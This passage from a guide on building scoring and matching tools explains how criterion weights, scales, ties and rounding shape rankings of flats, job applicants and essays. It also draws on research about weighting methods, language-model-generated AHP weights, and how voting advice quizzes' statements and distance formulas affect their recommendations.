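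Ties need a rule too. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) gives Montenegro and Uruguay 0.862 each and ranks both 48th, with Oman next at 50th. A spreadsheet that sorts only by total may leave tied rows in their original order. This does no harm with flats, but it favours whichever of two tied applicants comes first in the file. Before seeing any names, the employer should decide whether to settle a tie for the last interview by seeing both applicants, drawing lots or comparing them on one criterion.

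Rounding can create ties or hide them. In the four-flat example, C leads B by 0.77 to 0.76, but the two tie at 0.8 when scores are rounded to one decimal place. Showing four places, 0.7682 and 0.7564, makes the result look precise, although a rent increase of 22 a month on flat C would erase its lead. The tool should rank on unrounded totals and mark close results as close. To learn what counts as close, the assistant can ask the user, "How small a difference in rent would you ignore?"

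A cut-off turns a small difference in score into a difference in category. UNDP calls a country's human development "very high" from 0.800 upwards, a line it derived from the spread of countries' figures between 2004 and 2013. When China reached 0.813, Shen's (2026) report was titled *China enters very high human development group*. At the current pace, the world as a whole will reach the line around 2060 instead of around 2030, according to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025. At that rate, lowering the line by 0.01 would bring the date forward by ten years.

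Pass marks are especially risky on local scales. With a pass mark of 0.60, flat C scores 0.55 and fails when three flats are compared, but scores 0.77 and passes once D is added. An applicant's result could also depend on who else applied that week. An employer who wants a pass mark therefore needs fixed scales and a reason for the mark chosen. The assistant can ask, "What is the least that someone must be able to do on their first day?" The answer will often be a minimum on one criterion, such as fluent Spanish, rather than a total score.

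## Setting the weights

People describe weights as percentages, as in "rent counts 60%". The phrase has no definite meaning without the range of rents the scale covers, because moving from 0 to 1 on that scale can stand for a saving of 300 a month or 1,100.

### What a minute is worth

Take the budget-conscious user's weights of 0.6 for rent, 0.3 for commuting and 0.1 for area, and the original three flats on local scales. Going from the highest rent to the lowest saves 300 a month and adds 0.6 to a flat's total, so each 1 off the monthly rent adds 0.6/300 = 0.002. Going from the longest commute to the shortest saves 30 minutes and adds 0.3, so each minute adds 0.01. A minute therefore adds as much as 5 off the rent. In general:

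value of a minute = (commute weight / commute range) ÷ (rent weight / rent range)

By the same calculation, a square metre is worth 2 a month in rent. When flat D joined the list and widened the rent range, each 1 off the rent added only about 0.00055 to the score, so the value of a minute jumped to about 18 and that of a square metre rose to about 7.

These figures are easier to judge as an hourly rate. Someone who works 21 days a month and saves a minute each way saves 42 minutes a month. If the tool's weights make that saving worth 5 a month, the person's time is worth about 7 an hour, and at 18 a month it is worth about 26. Many users could quickly tell which rate is closer to what their time is worth to them, though few could say whether rent should count for 60% or 85% of the score.

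To keep a minute of commuting worth 5 in rent, the tool has to change the weights when the rent range changes. It multiplies the rent weight by the new range divided by the old one, 0.6 × 1,100/300 = 2.2, and then rescales all three weights to sum to 1. The new weights are 0.85 for rent, 0.12 for commuting and 0.04 for area. Flat A is first again with 0.85, ahead of C with 0.83 and B with 0.74, the same order as before D was added.

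### Swing weighting

Swing weighting obtains the weights by asking about the ranges directly. For the three flats it works like this:

1. The assistant describes an imaginary flat with the worst level on everything: 1,200 a month, 50 minutes from work and 45 square metres.
2. It asks which single improvement the user wants most: rent down to 900, the commute down to 20 minutes, or area up to 70 square metres. The user picks the commute, which gets 100 points.
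3. It asks how much the other improvements are worth by comparison. The user gives the lower rent 60 points and the extra space 40.
4. It divides each number by the sum, 200. The weights are 0.5 for commuting, 0.3 for rent and 0.2 for area.

Flat C comes first with 0.60, then B with 0.54 and A with 0.30. The questions fit the additive model because the imaginary flat has a total of zero, and moving one criterion from worst to best raises the total by that criterion's weight.

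Under these weights, cutting the commute by 30 minutes is worth 500 a month, or about 17 a minute. The assistant should check this with the user, for example by asking, "Would you really pay 500 more a month for a 20-minute commute instead of a 50-minute one?" If the user says 250 at most, the commute gets 50 points next to the 60 for rent, and the weights become 0.33 for commuting, 0.40 for rent and 0.27 for area. C's lead over the next flat then grows from 0.06 to 0.23, and A moves ahead of B.

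An important criterion can have little or no swing. Heating is essential, but if all three flats have it, its swing and weight are both zero. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, argue that the question of how much someone prefers one criterion to another is poorly defined, and that importance weights have no mathematical definition. When they taught systems engineering at West Point, the American military academy, their students would say they understood swing weights and then go back to rating importance.

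Their remedy is a grid with importance across the top and range of variation down the side. People place each criterion in a cell, and one that is high on both must get more weight than any other. For a 2005 review of about 100 US Army bases, three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the two dimensions. That is far too long for choosing a flat, but a hiring panel could use a small version, because the grid records why each criterion got its weight. A licence that every shortlisted applicant holds would go in the low-variation row, however much the job depends on it.

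Parnell and Trainor also describe a procedure for groups. Each person spreads 100 points over the criteria, taking their ranges into account, and those with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on the order of the criteria, then votes on weights that match that order and averages them. The analysts record any remaining disagreement and test whether it changes which option is preferred, which it often doesn't.

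A user who finds it hard to assign points can rank the improvements instead. The assistant then needs a rule for turning the ranks into weights, and its choice of rule is another hidden choice. The rank-sum rule gives three ranked criteria 3, 2 and 1 points, so the weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The rank-order centroid, which averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking, gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. If the user ranks commuting first, rent second and area third, flat C wins by 0.58 to 0.53 under the first rule, and flat B wins by 0.63 to 0.56 under the second. When the rules produce different winners, the assistant should ask the user for points after all.

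### How far people ignore the range

People who rate the importance of criteria mostly fail to adjust their ratings when a criterion's range changes, even when told to. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had students weight six criteria for choosing an apartment, including the number of break-ins a year, then repeat the task with a narrower or wider range of break-ins. The instructions explained that weights depend on ranges, but the 20 students who managed the task did not adjust their weights properly. In a second experiment with only two criteria for cars, the researchers doubled one range and asked outright whether the weights should change, and most students said no.

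The researchers suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to drop it when the list of options changes. This is partly reasonable, since someone who says that safety matters most to them is describing a lasting attitude that one extra listing doesn't change. But the tool needs a number that fits its scale, and that attitude doesn't provide one.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. The results below, taken from Monat's literature review, use an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all.

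| Method | What people do | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | Rate how important each criterion is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Rate the move from worst to best | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | Say how much of one criterion they would give up for another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

The index comes from von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. They tested two methods, one in which people directly state ratios between criteria and one that estimates weights by regression. With both methods, people adjusted their weights too little when the ranges changed, though the regression method did better. The index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34.

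Adjusting the weights halfway may not be enough. The user with swing weights of 0.3 for rent, 0.5 for commuting and 0.2 for area should raise the rent weight to 0.61 when flat D joins the list, which keeps C ahead of B by 0.78 to 0.74. If the user leaves the weights alone, B wins by 0.76 to 0.71. If the user raises the rent weight only halfway, to 0.46, B still wins by 0.75 to 0.74. An assistant can do the multiplication itself, so it shouldn't rely on users to make this correction.

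Monat draws a different lesson from the same studies. He argues that analysts should fix global end points for the scales and then let people rate importance, because people think in terms of importance. He doubts that analysts should combine global scales with swing weights, because that seems to correct for the range twice. It doesn't correct twice, because a weight in the additive model is always the value of moving from one end of the scale to the other, whoever chose the ends. An importance rating gives the right value only if the range the user has in mind matches the scale. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.

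Swing questions therefore also work with fixed end points. For a growing list, the assistant should fix the end points first and then ask about them.

No method of asking is free of other distortions. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did. Sun's dissertation, *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (2026), suggests that this may happen partly because the usual procedure compares every criterion with the most important one, which then acts as an anchor. Sun also examined the effects of describing a change as a gain or a loss, and considered asking trade-off questions both ways round as a remedy. In another of Sun's experiments, a bias towards the current situation affected people's weights, but working through the whole method greatly reduced its effect on the final decision.

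Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared five weighting methods in an internet experiment in which people supplied their own options and criteria. According to Monat, none was clearly best. The practical case for swing weighting is therefore fairly modest: it takes three short questions and refers to real changes, and people ignore the range much less than when they rate importance.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

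Researchers who have language models produce weights mostly use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A person compares the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 5 strong importance and 9 extreme importance. With rent at twice commuting and commuting at three times area, as in the earlier example, consistent answers look like this:

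| | Rent | Commute | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Commute | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Area | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

To get the weights, the method divides every entry by the sum of its column and then averages each row. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the budget weights.

If the user had instead called rent only twice as important as area, the weights would be 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17, and no set of weights could reproduce all three answers. The consistency ratio measures how bad the conflict is:

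consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers agree and grows as they conflict. The random index is the typical consistency index of a table filled in at random, and it is 0.58 for three criteria. For the conflicting answers, λ is 3.136, the consistency index is 0.068 and the ratio is 0.12. By convention, a ratio above 0.1 fails. Calling rent three times as important as area would still contradict the other answers, but the ratio would be 0.05, which passes.

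*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), on weighting the criteria in rubrics for AI-generated text, describes the index as a measure of how well the weights reproduce the comparisons. The index is useful for catching slips, but it can't detect that a comparison left out the range of each criterion. The first table has a perfect ratio of 0, yet its weights imply that a minute of commuting is worth 5 a month in rent with three flats and 18 with four. The solution is to ask people to compare improvements instead of criterion names: "How many times as much would you value rent falling from 1,200 to 900 as your commute falling from 50 minutes to 20?"

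### Weights from a language model

The experiment by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how little such a test establishes. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a set of 20 goals from areas such as travel, dining, health and finance. For each goal, the model produced four to six main criteria, divided each into two to four smaller ones, and filled in a comparison table for every group. Of the 117 tables, 67 (57.3%) were consistent enough, with a ratio of 0.1 or less. Across all the tables, the average ratio was 0.105 and the worst was 0.404.

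The researchers then ran a repair program that changes the entries causing the most conflict while keeping the weights as close as possible to the originals. All 117 tables then passed, with an average ratio of 0.007. The program had no information about what users wanted, so the improvement from 57% to 100% doesn't show whether the weights match their preferences.

Repairs can also change the winner. In the conflicting example, changing the comparison of rent with area from two to six gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and flat A wins. Changing the comparison of commuting with area from three to one gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and flat C wins. Both repaired tables are consistent, and only the user knows which answer was a mistake. An assistant can ask, "You said rent matters twice as much as area, but your other answers imply six times. Which answer looks wrong?"

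CritLens, the software that Wu and colleagues built, does let users find and correct such conflicts on a map of the comparisons. Eight people who tried it rated dragging the weights 4.75 out of 5 and the map 3.88. Those with little background in the method found the map abstract.

Other systems leave the user out almost entirely. In *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system by the same researchers, several instances of a model read documents and propose comparisons. A "leader" instance then adds constraints, such as safety being much more important than cost, and a program finds consistent weights that satisfy them. A model therefore makes the value choice of how much safety should outweigh cost. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) goes further and calculates the comparisons from statistical distances in the data, so they are consistent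 "by design" but involve no human judgment.

People are not reliably consistent either. For *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, pairs of trained law students compared criteria for deciding legal questions. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. A model that passes a consistency test more often than law students is better at the arithmetic, but a person who gives inconsistent answers may still know much better than the model what they want.

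The same study tested whether the method brings models closer to expert judgments. On 60 legal questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 44 correctly (73.3%) with ordinary prompting and 49 (81.7%) when a coordinating model organised several instances to carry out the method. With a single prompt containing the full procedure, GPT-4o-mini improved to 78.3%, but the three other models got worse, and Llama 3 fell from 68.3% to 53.3%. All four models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence about current assistants.

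Legal questions are also the wrong test for personal weights, because experts can mark answers to them as right or wrong but can't do that for a user's view that a shorter commute is worth 17 a month. One of the legal questions, for example, is which body of American law governs a contract for the sale of a microwave.

The study's second test comes closer to a ranking tool. The researchers took the top ten universities from two published rankings, QS and U.S. News, and had two models put each list in order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The structured method raised agreement in two cases and lowered it in two:

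| Ranking | Model | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QS | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| QS | Qwen2.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| U.S. News | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| U.S. News | Qwen2.5 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Ten universities form 45 pairs, and the change from 0.38 to 0.42 comes from a single pair. The two published top tens share only six universities, so a model can't match both. Matching QS shows that a model has reproduced QS's priorities, but a student who cares about small classes or low fees may have no use for either ranking.

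Consistency has the same limit. A table that makes area twice as important as commuting and six times as important as rent is perfectly consistent, and so is a table with those ratios reversed. One ranks flat A first with 0.60, and the other ranks flat C first with 0.80. Model-generated weights can still be a reasonable first guess about a typical renter. For the guess to be useful to this renter, the assistant has to express it in a form they can reject, such as a price per minute of commuting.

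### A stated weight and its actual influence

Even weights the user set can mislead people about which criterion decides the ranking. Suppose a teacher makes argument worth 70% of the mark and grammar 30%, and scores both out of 10.

| Essay | Argument | Grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |

Essay 3 ranks above essay 2 despite its weaker argument, and both essays with good grammar rank above both with bad grammar. This happens because the grammar scores vary much more than the argument scores. Their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 9, compared with 0.25 for argument. The two sets of scores are uncorrelated, so each criterion adds its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the totals, which comes to 0.12 for argument and 0.81 for grammar. Argument therefore accounts for 13%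 of the variance in the totals, even though it has 70% of the weight.

In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) measure a criterion's influence similarly, as the share of the variance in the totals that would disappear, on average, if that criterion were fixed. They imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each, publications account for 78% of the variance in the totals. The paper gives the other two 1.6% each, but its formula gives 11% each, which makes the three shares add up to 100%.

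Correlation has a similar effect. Suppose the dean puts all three scores on scales with the same variance, but people who teach well also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for both teaching and administration, but 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, although the published weights are equal. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that stated weights rarely matched influence. In most cases, no set of weights could have produced the stated importance because of the correlations.

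This doesn't always require new weights. The teacher's weights of 70 and 30 make one point for argument worth 2.3 points for grammar. If the teacher accepts that ratio, essay 3 deserves to win, because it is six points better on grammar and only one point worse on argument. To give argument 70% of the influence in this class, the teacher would have to raise its weight to about 90%, making one point for argument worth nine for grammar. The next class's essays would require a different weight.

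So the assistant should tell the teacher about the gap and ask what the weight was for. If the teacher wanted argument to decide most grades, the problem may be the scoring, since a criterion barely distinguishes between students when every argument gets a 7 or an 8. More detailed descriptions of a 3, a 5 and a 9 would help more than a higher weight. Students who read "argument 70%" on a course page should also know that grammar may account for the differences between their grades.

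### The argument over equal weights

Equal weights, which Wu and colleagues call "an unbiased starting point", don't represent a single set of preferences, because the value they imply for a minute rises from 10 a month to 37 when flat D joins the list. Each concern's total weight also depends on how many criteria the list splits it into, as the example with three commuting criteria showed.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) offers a better defence of equal weights. One of its examples used graduate students' test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous universities to predict how lecturers would later rate them. Adding the three with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison.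 In a study at Illinois, equal weights predicted students' grades with a correlation of 0.60, compared with an average of 0.33 for human judges and 0.57 for weights fitted statistically to part of the data and then applied to the rest.

Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because they pick up chance patterns in small samples. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better. Equal weights also give up little accuracy because nearly any sensible weights produce similar totals, which decision analysts call a flat maximum. For two uncorrelated criteria X and Y with the same variance, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

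Two conditions limit this defence even for predictions. Dawes calls it "nonsensical" to add incomparable numbers such as test scores and grades without first putting them on scales with the same spread. The criteria also mustn't pull against each other. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the correlation between the two totals is:

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

It is 0.93 when r is 0.5, but 0.50 when r is −0.5 and zero when r is −0.8. Lists of flats often have negative correlations, because homes near the centre cost more and people drop flats that are bad in every respect. Among the three flats, rent and commuting scores are exact opposites. The weights therefore matter most when the criteria conflict, which is also when someone would bother to build a tool.

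The larger difference is that Dawes could check his predictions by comparing the totals with the grades the students went on to get. No later outcome would show that equal weights were correct for space and commuting time. The user may be happy in flat C, but that wouldn't show how happy they would have been in flat A, or which weights were right.

Dawes also describes a dispute over values in Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups and others objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate bullets on three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way was better than the existing one on all three criteria,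 and every party accepted it.

Equal weights worked there as a compromise between people who disagreed, and a hiring panel or a family could use them in the same way. But they weren't neutral, because the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so the two forms of harm together got two thirds of the weight. Someone choosing a flat alone has nobody to compromise with, and gains nothing from weighting three concerns equally when some matter more to them.

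Simulations also support asking users for their weights. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) assumes that people have true weights but report them with random errors, and tests how good the resulting decisions are. Reported ratios did better than ranks when the errors were small or moderate, and about as well when they were large. Both did much better than equal weights in every case. Real errors are partly systematic because people tend to ignore ranges, so the advantage over equal weights is probably smaller in practice. It is largest for users with strong priorities, whom equal weights serve worst.

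Dawes's defence applies better to the hiring rubric than to the flats. The employer wants to predict how applicants will do the job, can later find out how those hired did, and usually has too few past hires to fit weights statistically. Equal weights on experience and the test are a reasonable start once both scales have a similar spread. But someone still has to decide what doing the job well means. It could mean answering more calls per hour or having fewer customers who need to call back, and good predictors of one may be poor predictors of the other. The assistant should ask, "What would make you say after a year that this was the right person?"

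## Writing a quiz that matches people to options

People can usually say whether they agree with a statement, even if they can't say what a minute of commuting is worth to them. A matching quiz asks them to respond to statements on a scale, such as agree, neutral and disagree. A formula then measures the distance between their answers and each option's positions, and the quiz ranks the options from nearest to farthest.

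Career tests and product finders often work this way, but researchers know most about voting advice applications, which match voters to parties. These are easier to study because parties state their positions in public, rival quizzes cover the same election, and some builders give researchers the answers of hundreds of thousands of voters. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues estimate in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used such a quiz before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

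### Two extra statements

Suppose a quiz gives a party one point for each statement on which it agrees with the user.

| Statement | User | Party X | Party Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build nuclear power stations | No | No | Yes |
| Make museums free | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban private fireworks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower the motorway speed limit | Yes | No | Yes |

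Suppose party X leads party Y by 3 to 2. The builder then adds "The motorway speed limit is too high" and "Cars should drive more slowly on motorways". The user and party Y say yes to both, so Y wins by 4 to 3, although the user has expressed no new opinion. Splitting the commute into three criteria changed the ranking of the flats in the same way. The user could see those columns side by side, but a quiz often shows one statement at a time, which can make the overlap harder to notice.

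Many quizzes let users mark a statement as more or less important. If this user halves the weight of all three speed statements, X leads again by 3 to 2.5. But the user would have to notice the repetition and realise that the importance button could correct it.

A less obvious case is a headphone quiz that asks whether the user travels by train, works in an open office and gets distracted easily. If each yes adds a point for noise cancelling, the quiz can count that one need three times, and a single question about sound quality can't outweigh the total.

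Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, analysed data from Smartvote, the main Swiss quiz, and found groups of questions on which voters' answers had correlations of about 0.8. They point out that this gives those topics extra influence on the result. But as with criteria, a high correlation is only a reason to check for overlap, since people who want higher benefits often want higher taxes too. A better test is whether someone could sensibly agree with one statement and reject the other.

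### Choosing and wording the statements

*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) measured how much the choice of statements matters even when nobody is trying to favour a party. The builders of a Flemish quiz for the 2007 Belgian election had shortlisted 50 statements, from which they would choose 36. They had the parties' positions on all 50, and a telephone survey supplied the answers of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens.

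There are 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50. The researchers drew 500,000 of them at random and worked out which party came first for each citizen under each set.

| Party | Average share of first places | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest share | Vote in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats and allies | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 5% and 32% | 29.6% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 4% and 26% | 19.0% |
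| Liberals and allies | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 0.3% and 23% | 18.8% |

The lowest and highest shares are extremes from half a million draws. The results followed a bell curve, so about two thirds of the sets gave the Christian Democrats between 12% and 20%. That range is still wide, given that political scientists from four universities had balanced the list by topic and the parties had accepted it. When the researchers gave more weight to the topics that each party stressed in its manifesto, the average standard deviation across the five main parties rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

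Independent builders probably differ by more than this, because any two sets of 36 statements drawn from the same 50 share at least 22. Walgrave and colleagues cite a comparison of two Dutch quizzes from the 2006 election, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, in which only 43% of the people who used both got the same advice. The choice of statements may not explain all of the disagreement, since quizzes can also differ in their formulas and in how they record the parties' positions.

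The socialists and their allies came first for 39% of citizens on average but won only 16% of the vote. The shortlist may have favoured them, or many citizens may have agreed with the socialists on policy but voted for someone else out of habit or because they preferred another leader. A builder therefore can't use election results to judge whether the statements are fair.

A statement's wording also affects how people answer it. Field experiments with Dutch quizzes compared positive and negative versions of the same proposal, such as allowing cars into a city centre and banning them from it, and found modest differences in answers. If a rewording moves 5 users in 100 from yes to no on one statement out of 30, it changes the winner only for those of the 5 whose two best options were nearly level. The risk is greater when the wording of many statements tilts answers in the same direction.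 Walgrave and colleagues mention an earlier Dutch analysis which argued that left-wing or right-wing wording, together with uneven coverage of issues, had favoured some parties in the 2006 quizzes.

### Measuring the distance

Smartvote scores answers to its policy questions as 0 (no), 25 (rather no), 75 (rather yes) or 100 (yes). Suppose a voter says yes to four statements. Candidate P says yes to three and no to the fourth, while Candidate Q says "rather yes" to all four. Three well-known quizzes use different formulas, and each formula gives a different result here.

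| Formula | Used by | Candidate P | Candidate Q | Nearer to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the identical answers | StemWijzer | 3 | 0 | P |
| Add up the gaps | Wahl-O-Mat (Germany) | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| Square the gaps, add them and take the square root | Smartvote | 100 | 50 | Q |

Squaring the gaps makes one gap of 100 count as much as sixteen gaps of 25. Whether complete disagreement on one issue is worse than lukewarm support on four is a value choice, and an assistant can ask the user, "Would you prefer someone who backs you fully on three issues and opposes you on the fourth, or someone who half agrees with you on all four?"

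The formula also sets the match percentage. Smartvote divides the distance by the largest possible distance, here 200, and subtracts the result from 1. Candidate P gets a 50% match despite agreeing completely with the voter on three of the four questions, while Q gets 75%. If the quiz added up the gaps instead, both would get 75%. Berdoz and colleagues found that many real voters' best match scored below 70%, and that typical scores differed by party.

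They also ran seven formulas on the answers of 485,838 people who used Smartvote before the 2023 Swiss election. For each formula, they calculated each party's share of the top places on voters' lists. The Centre, a party in the middle of the spectrum, got 21.9% with Smartvote's own formula, 19.7% with Wahl-O-Mat's and 16.1% with StemWijzer's. The Social Democrats' share rose in the same order, from 14.8% to 16.7% to 18.8%.

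Accuracy doesn't settle which formula to use. The top recommendation came from the voter's preferred party in 41.0% of cases with Smartvote's formula, 41.8% with Wahl-O-Mat's and 35.7% with StemWijzer's, which counts identical answers. That is some evidence against counting identical answers, but the other two formulas did about equally well. The comparison also assumes that voters already know which party suits them and so have little need for a quiz.

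Squared distances favor options with positions near the middle of the scale. When Berdoz and colleagues softened every answer from one party's candidates, for example from "yes" to "rather yes", the party's share of top places rose by an average of 207% with Smartvote's formula and 46% with Wahl-O-Mat's, but fell by 36% with StemWijzer's. An assistant can create the same advantage in a career quiz by accident. If it has little information about project management and gives the job 3 out of 5 on every trait, the job will never be far from anyone's answers.

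A related mistake is to treat "neutral" and "don't know" as the same answer. When a quiz counts identical answers, a user who clicks "neutral" because they have never thought about the subject gains a point of agreement with every neutral option. If the assistant has also entered "neutral" wherever it couldn't find an option's position, users who know the least will match the options it knows least about. Smartvote avoids the first problem by giving questions the user leaves unanswered a weight of zero. An assistant should do the same for options' unknown positions, and show how many statements each match is based on.

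The importance buttons contain another hidden choice. On Smartvote, marking a question as more important gives it a weight of 2, and marking it as less important gives it 0.5:

distance = square root of the sum of (weight × gap)²

The formula multiplies the gap by the weight and then squares the result, so a question with a weight of 2 counts four times as much in the sum as an unmarked one, and a question with a weight of 0.5 counts a quarter as much. Smartvote publishes the weights on an information page but doesn't show them next to the buttons.

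### How far someone could push the result

Berdoz and colleagues also tested how much someone could deliberately help a particular party or candidate by changing the design of the quiz.

| What the manipulator changes | Largest gain | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of questions | 261% | A party |
| The rule for breaking ties | 210% | A single candidate |
| The distance formula | 105% | A party |
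| The values behind the importance buttons | About 15% | A party |

These are relative gains in how often the quiz recommends the party or candidate. A party with 5% of the top places would end up with 18% after a 261% gain. The gains are best cases for a deliberate manipulator and don't measure the bias of an ordinary quiz. To get the largest gain from the choice of questions, for instance, someone has to know how voters will answer and search for the set that helps one party most. In the canton of St. Gallen, the Greens could have gained 120% from the twelve questions that helped them most.

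A pilot survey might supply enough of that knowledge. In a separate test, the researchers designed an artificial candidate to appeal to as many voters in Zurich as possible. The most visible real candidate appeared among the top recommendations for 24.8% of voters. The artificial one reached 53.4% using all the voters' answers, and 51.7% using only 1% of them.

The 105% figure for the formula overstates the effect of the choice most builders face. It matches the rise in the Swiss People's Party's share from 4.4% to 9.0% between two formulas. None of the quizzes in the comparison uses one of these formulas, and Smartvote abandoned the other in 2010. Switching between the three formulas in the earlier example changes no party's share by more than about 40%.

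Smartvote lists tied candidates alphabetically, which favors those whose surnames come early in the alphabet. Ties are most likely when a voter answers only a few questions. Berdoz and colleagues suggest a random order derived from the voter's ID, so that no name has an advantage overall but the same voter always sees the same list.

The researchers changed the values of the importance buttons from 0.5 and 2 to 0.1 and 10, and then to 0.9 and 1.1. The first change favoured parties on the left and right, and the second favoured the centre. A gain of 15% is small for such drastic changes, but party totals don't show switches that cancel out. If a thousand voters switch from X to Y and another thousand from Y to X, the totals stay the same even though two thousand people get a different answer.

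The Belgian simulation drew its statements at random, so it is a better guide to what happens by accident. The Christian Democrats' share averaged 16.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the random choice of statements alone commonly changed their share by about a quarter.

### Whether the result changes anyone's mind

Germann and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2024 British general election. In the first, 3,350 members of an online panel answered 25 policy questions. Half answered them in a quiz called WhoGetsMyVote, which then showed a bar chart ranking the parties, and the other half answered them without seeing a ranking. The researchers therefore knew which party the quiz had ranked first, or would have, for each person, and could test whether people moved towards it.

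| Effect on views of the top-ranked party | Straight after the quiz | Three days later | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close it seems on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share intending to vote for it, or who did | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points |

The last figure is not statistically significant. But among people who were undecided before the quiz, seeing the ranking raised the share who voted for the top party by 6.7 percentage points. This estimate comes from a subgroup and from people's own reports of how they voted, so it is less certain than the effects on the whole panel. The researchers found no effect on whether people voted.

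Most earlier experiments had found no effect on preferences either. Many were done without access to the quiz's advice and only counted how many people changed parties. That count can miss an effect because a quiz makes some people switch and confirms others in their choice. Germann and colleagues also found no effect when they analysed their own data this way.

The second experiment took place outside a survey, in the public version of the quiz. The software asked a random half of users how likely they were to vote for each party before showing the ranking, and the other half afterwards. Among about 29,000 users, seeing the ranking modestly raised the likelihood of voting for the top party, by roughly half as much as in the panel. The researchers think the paid panel members were probably more attentive.

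Germann and colleagues describe the change in how close a party seems to participants as a gain in knowledge, but it is knowledge only as far as the ranking is right. If the quiz had used other statements or another formula, some participants would have seen a different party at the top and presumably moved towards that one instead. People without a settled view are the most open to this influence, and they also have the most reason to take a quiz about parties, careers or anything else.

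### Asking a chatbot instead

Some voters now ask an AI assistant for voting advice instead of taking a quiz. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an American voter, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked Claude how to vote strategically to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman went through to the general election. Such advice depends on a forecast of the race and on how much risk of a Pratt victory the voter would accept to support a candidate she liked better. How much risk to accept is a value choice, and a quiz about policy statements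 would not have covered it.

The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas before the election of 29 October 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). According to Euronews (2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. Firstpost reports that the authority built the profiles from established Dutch quizzes.

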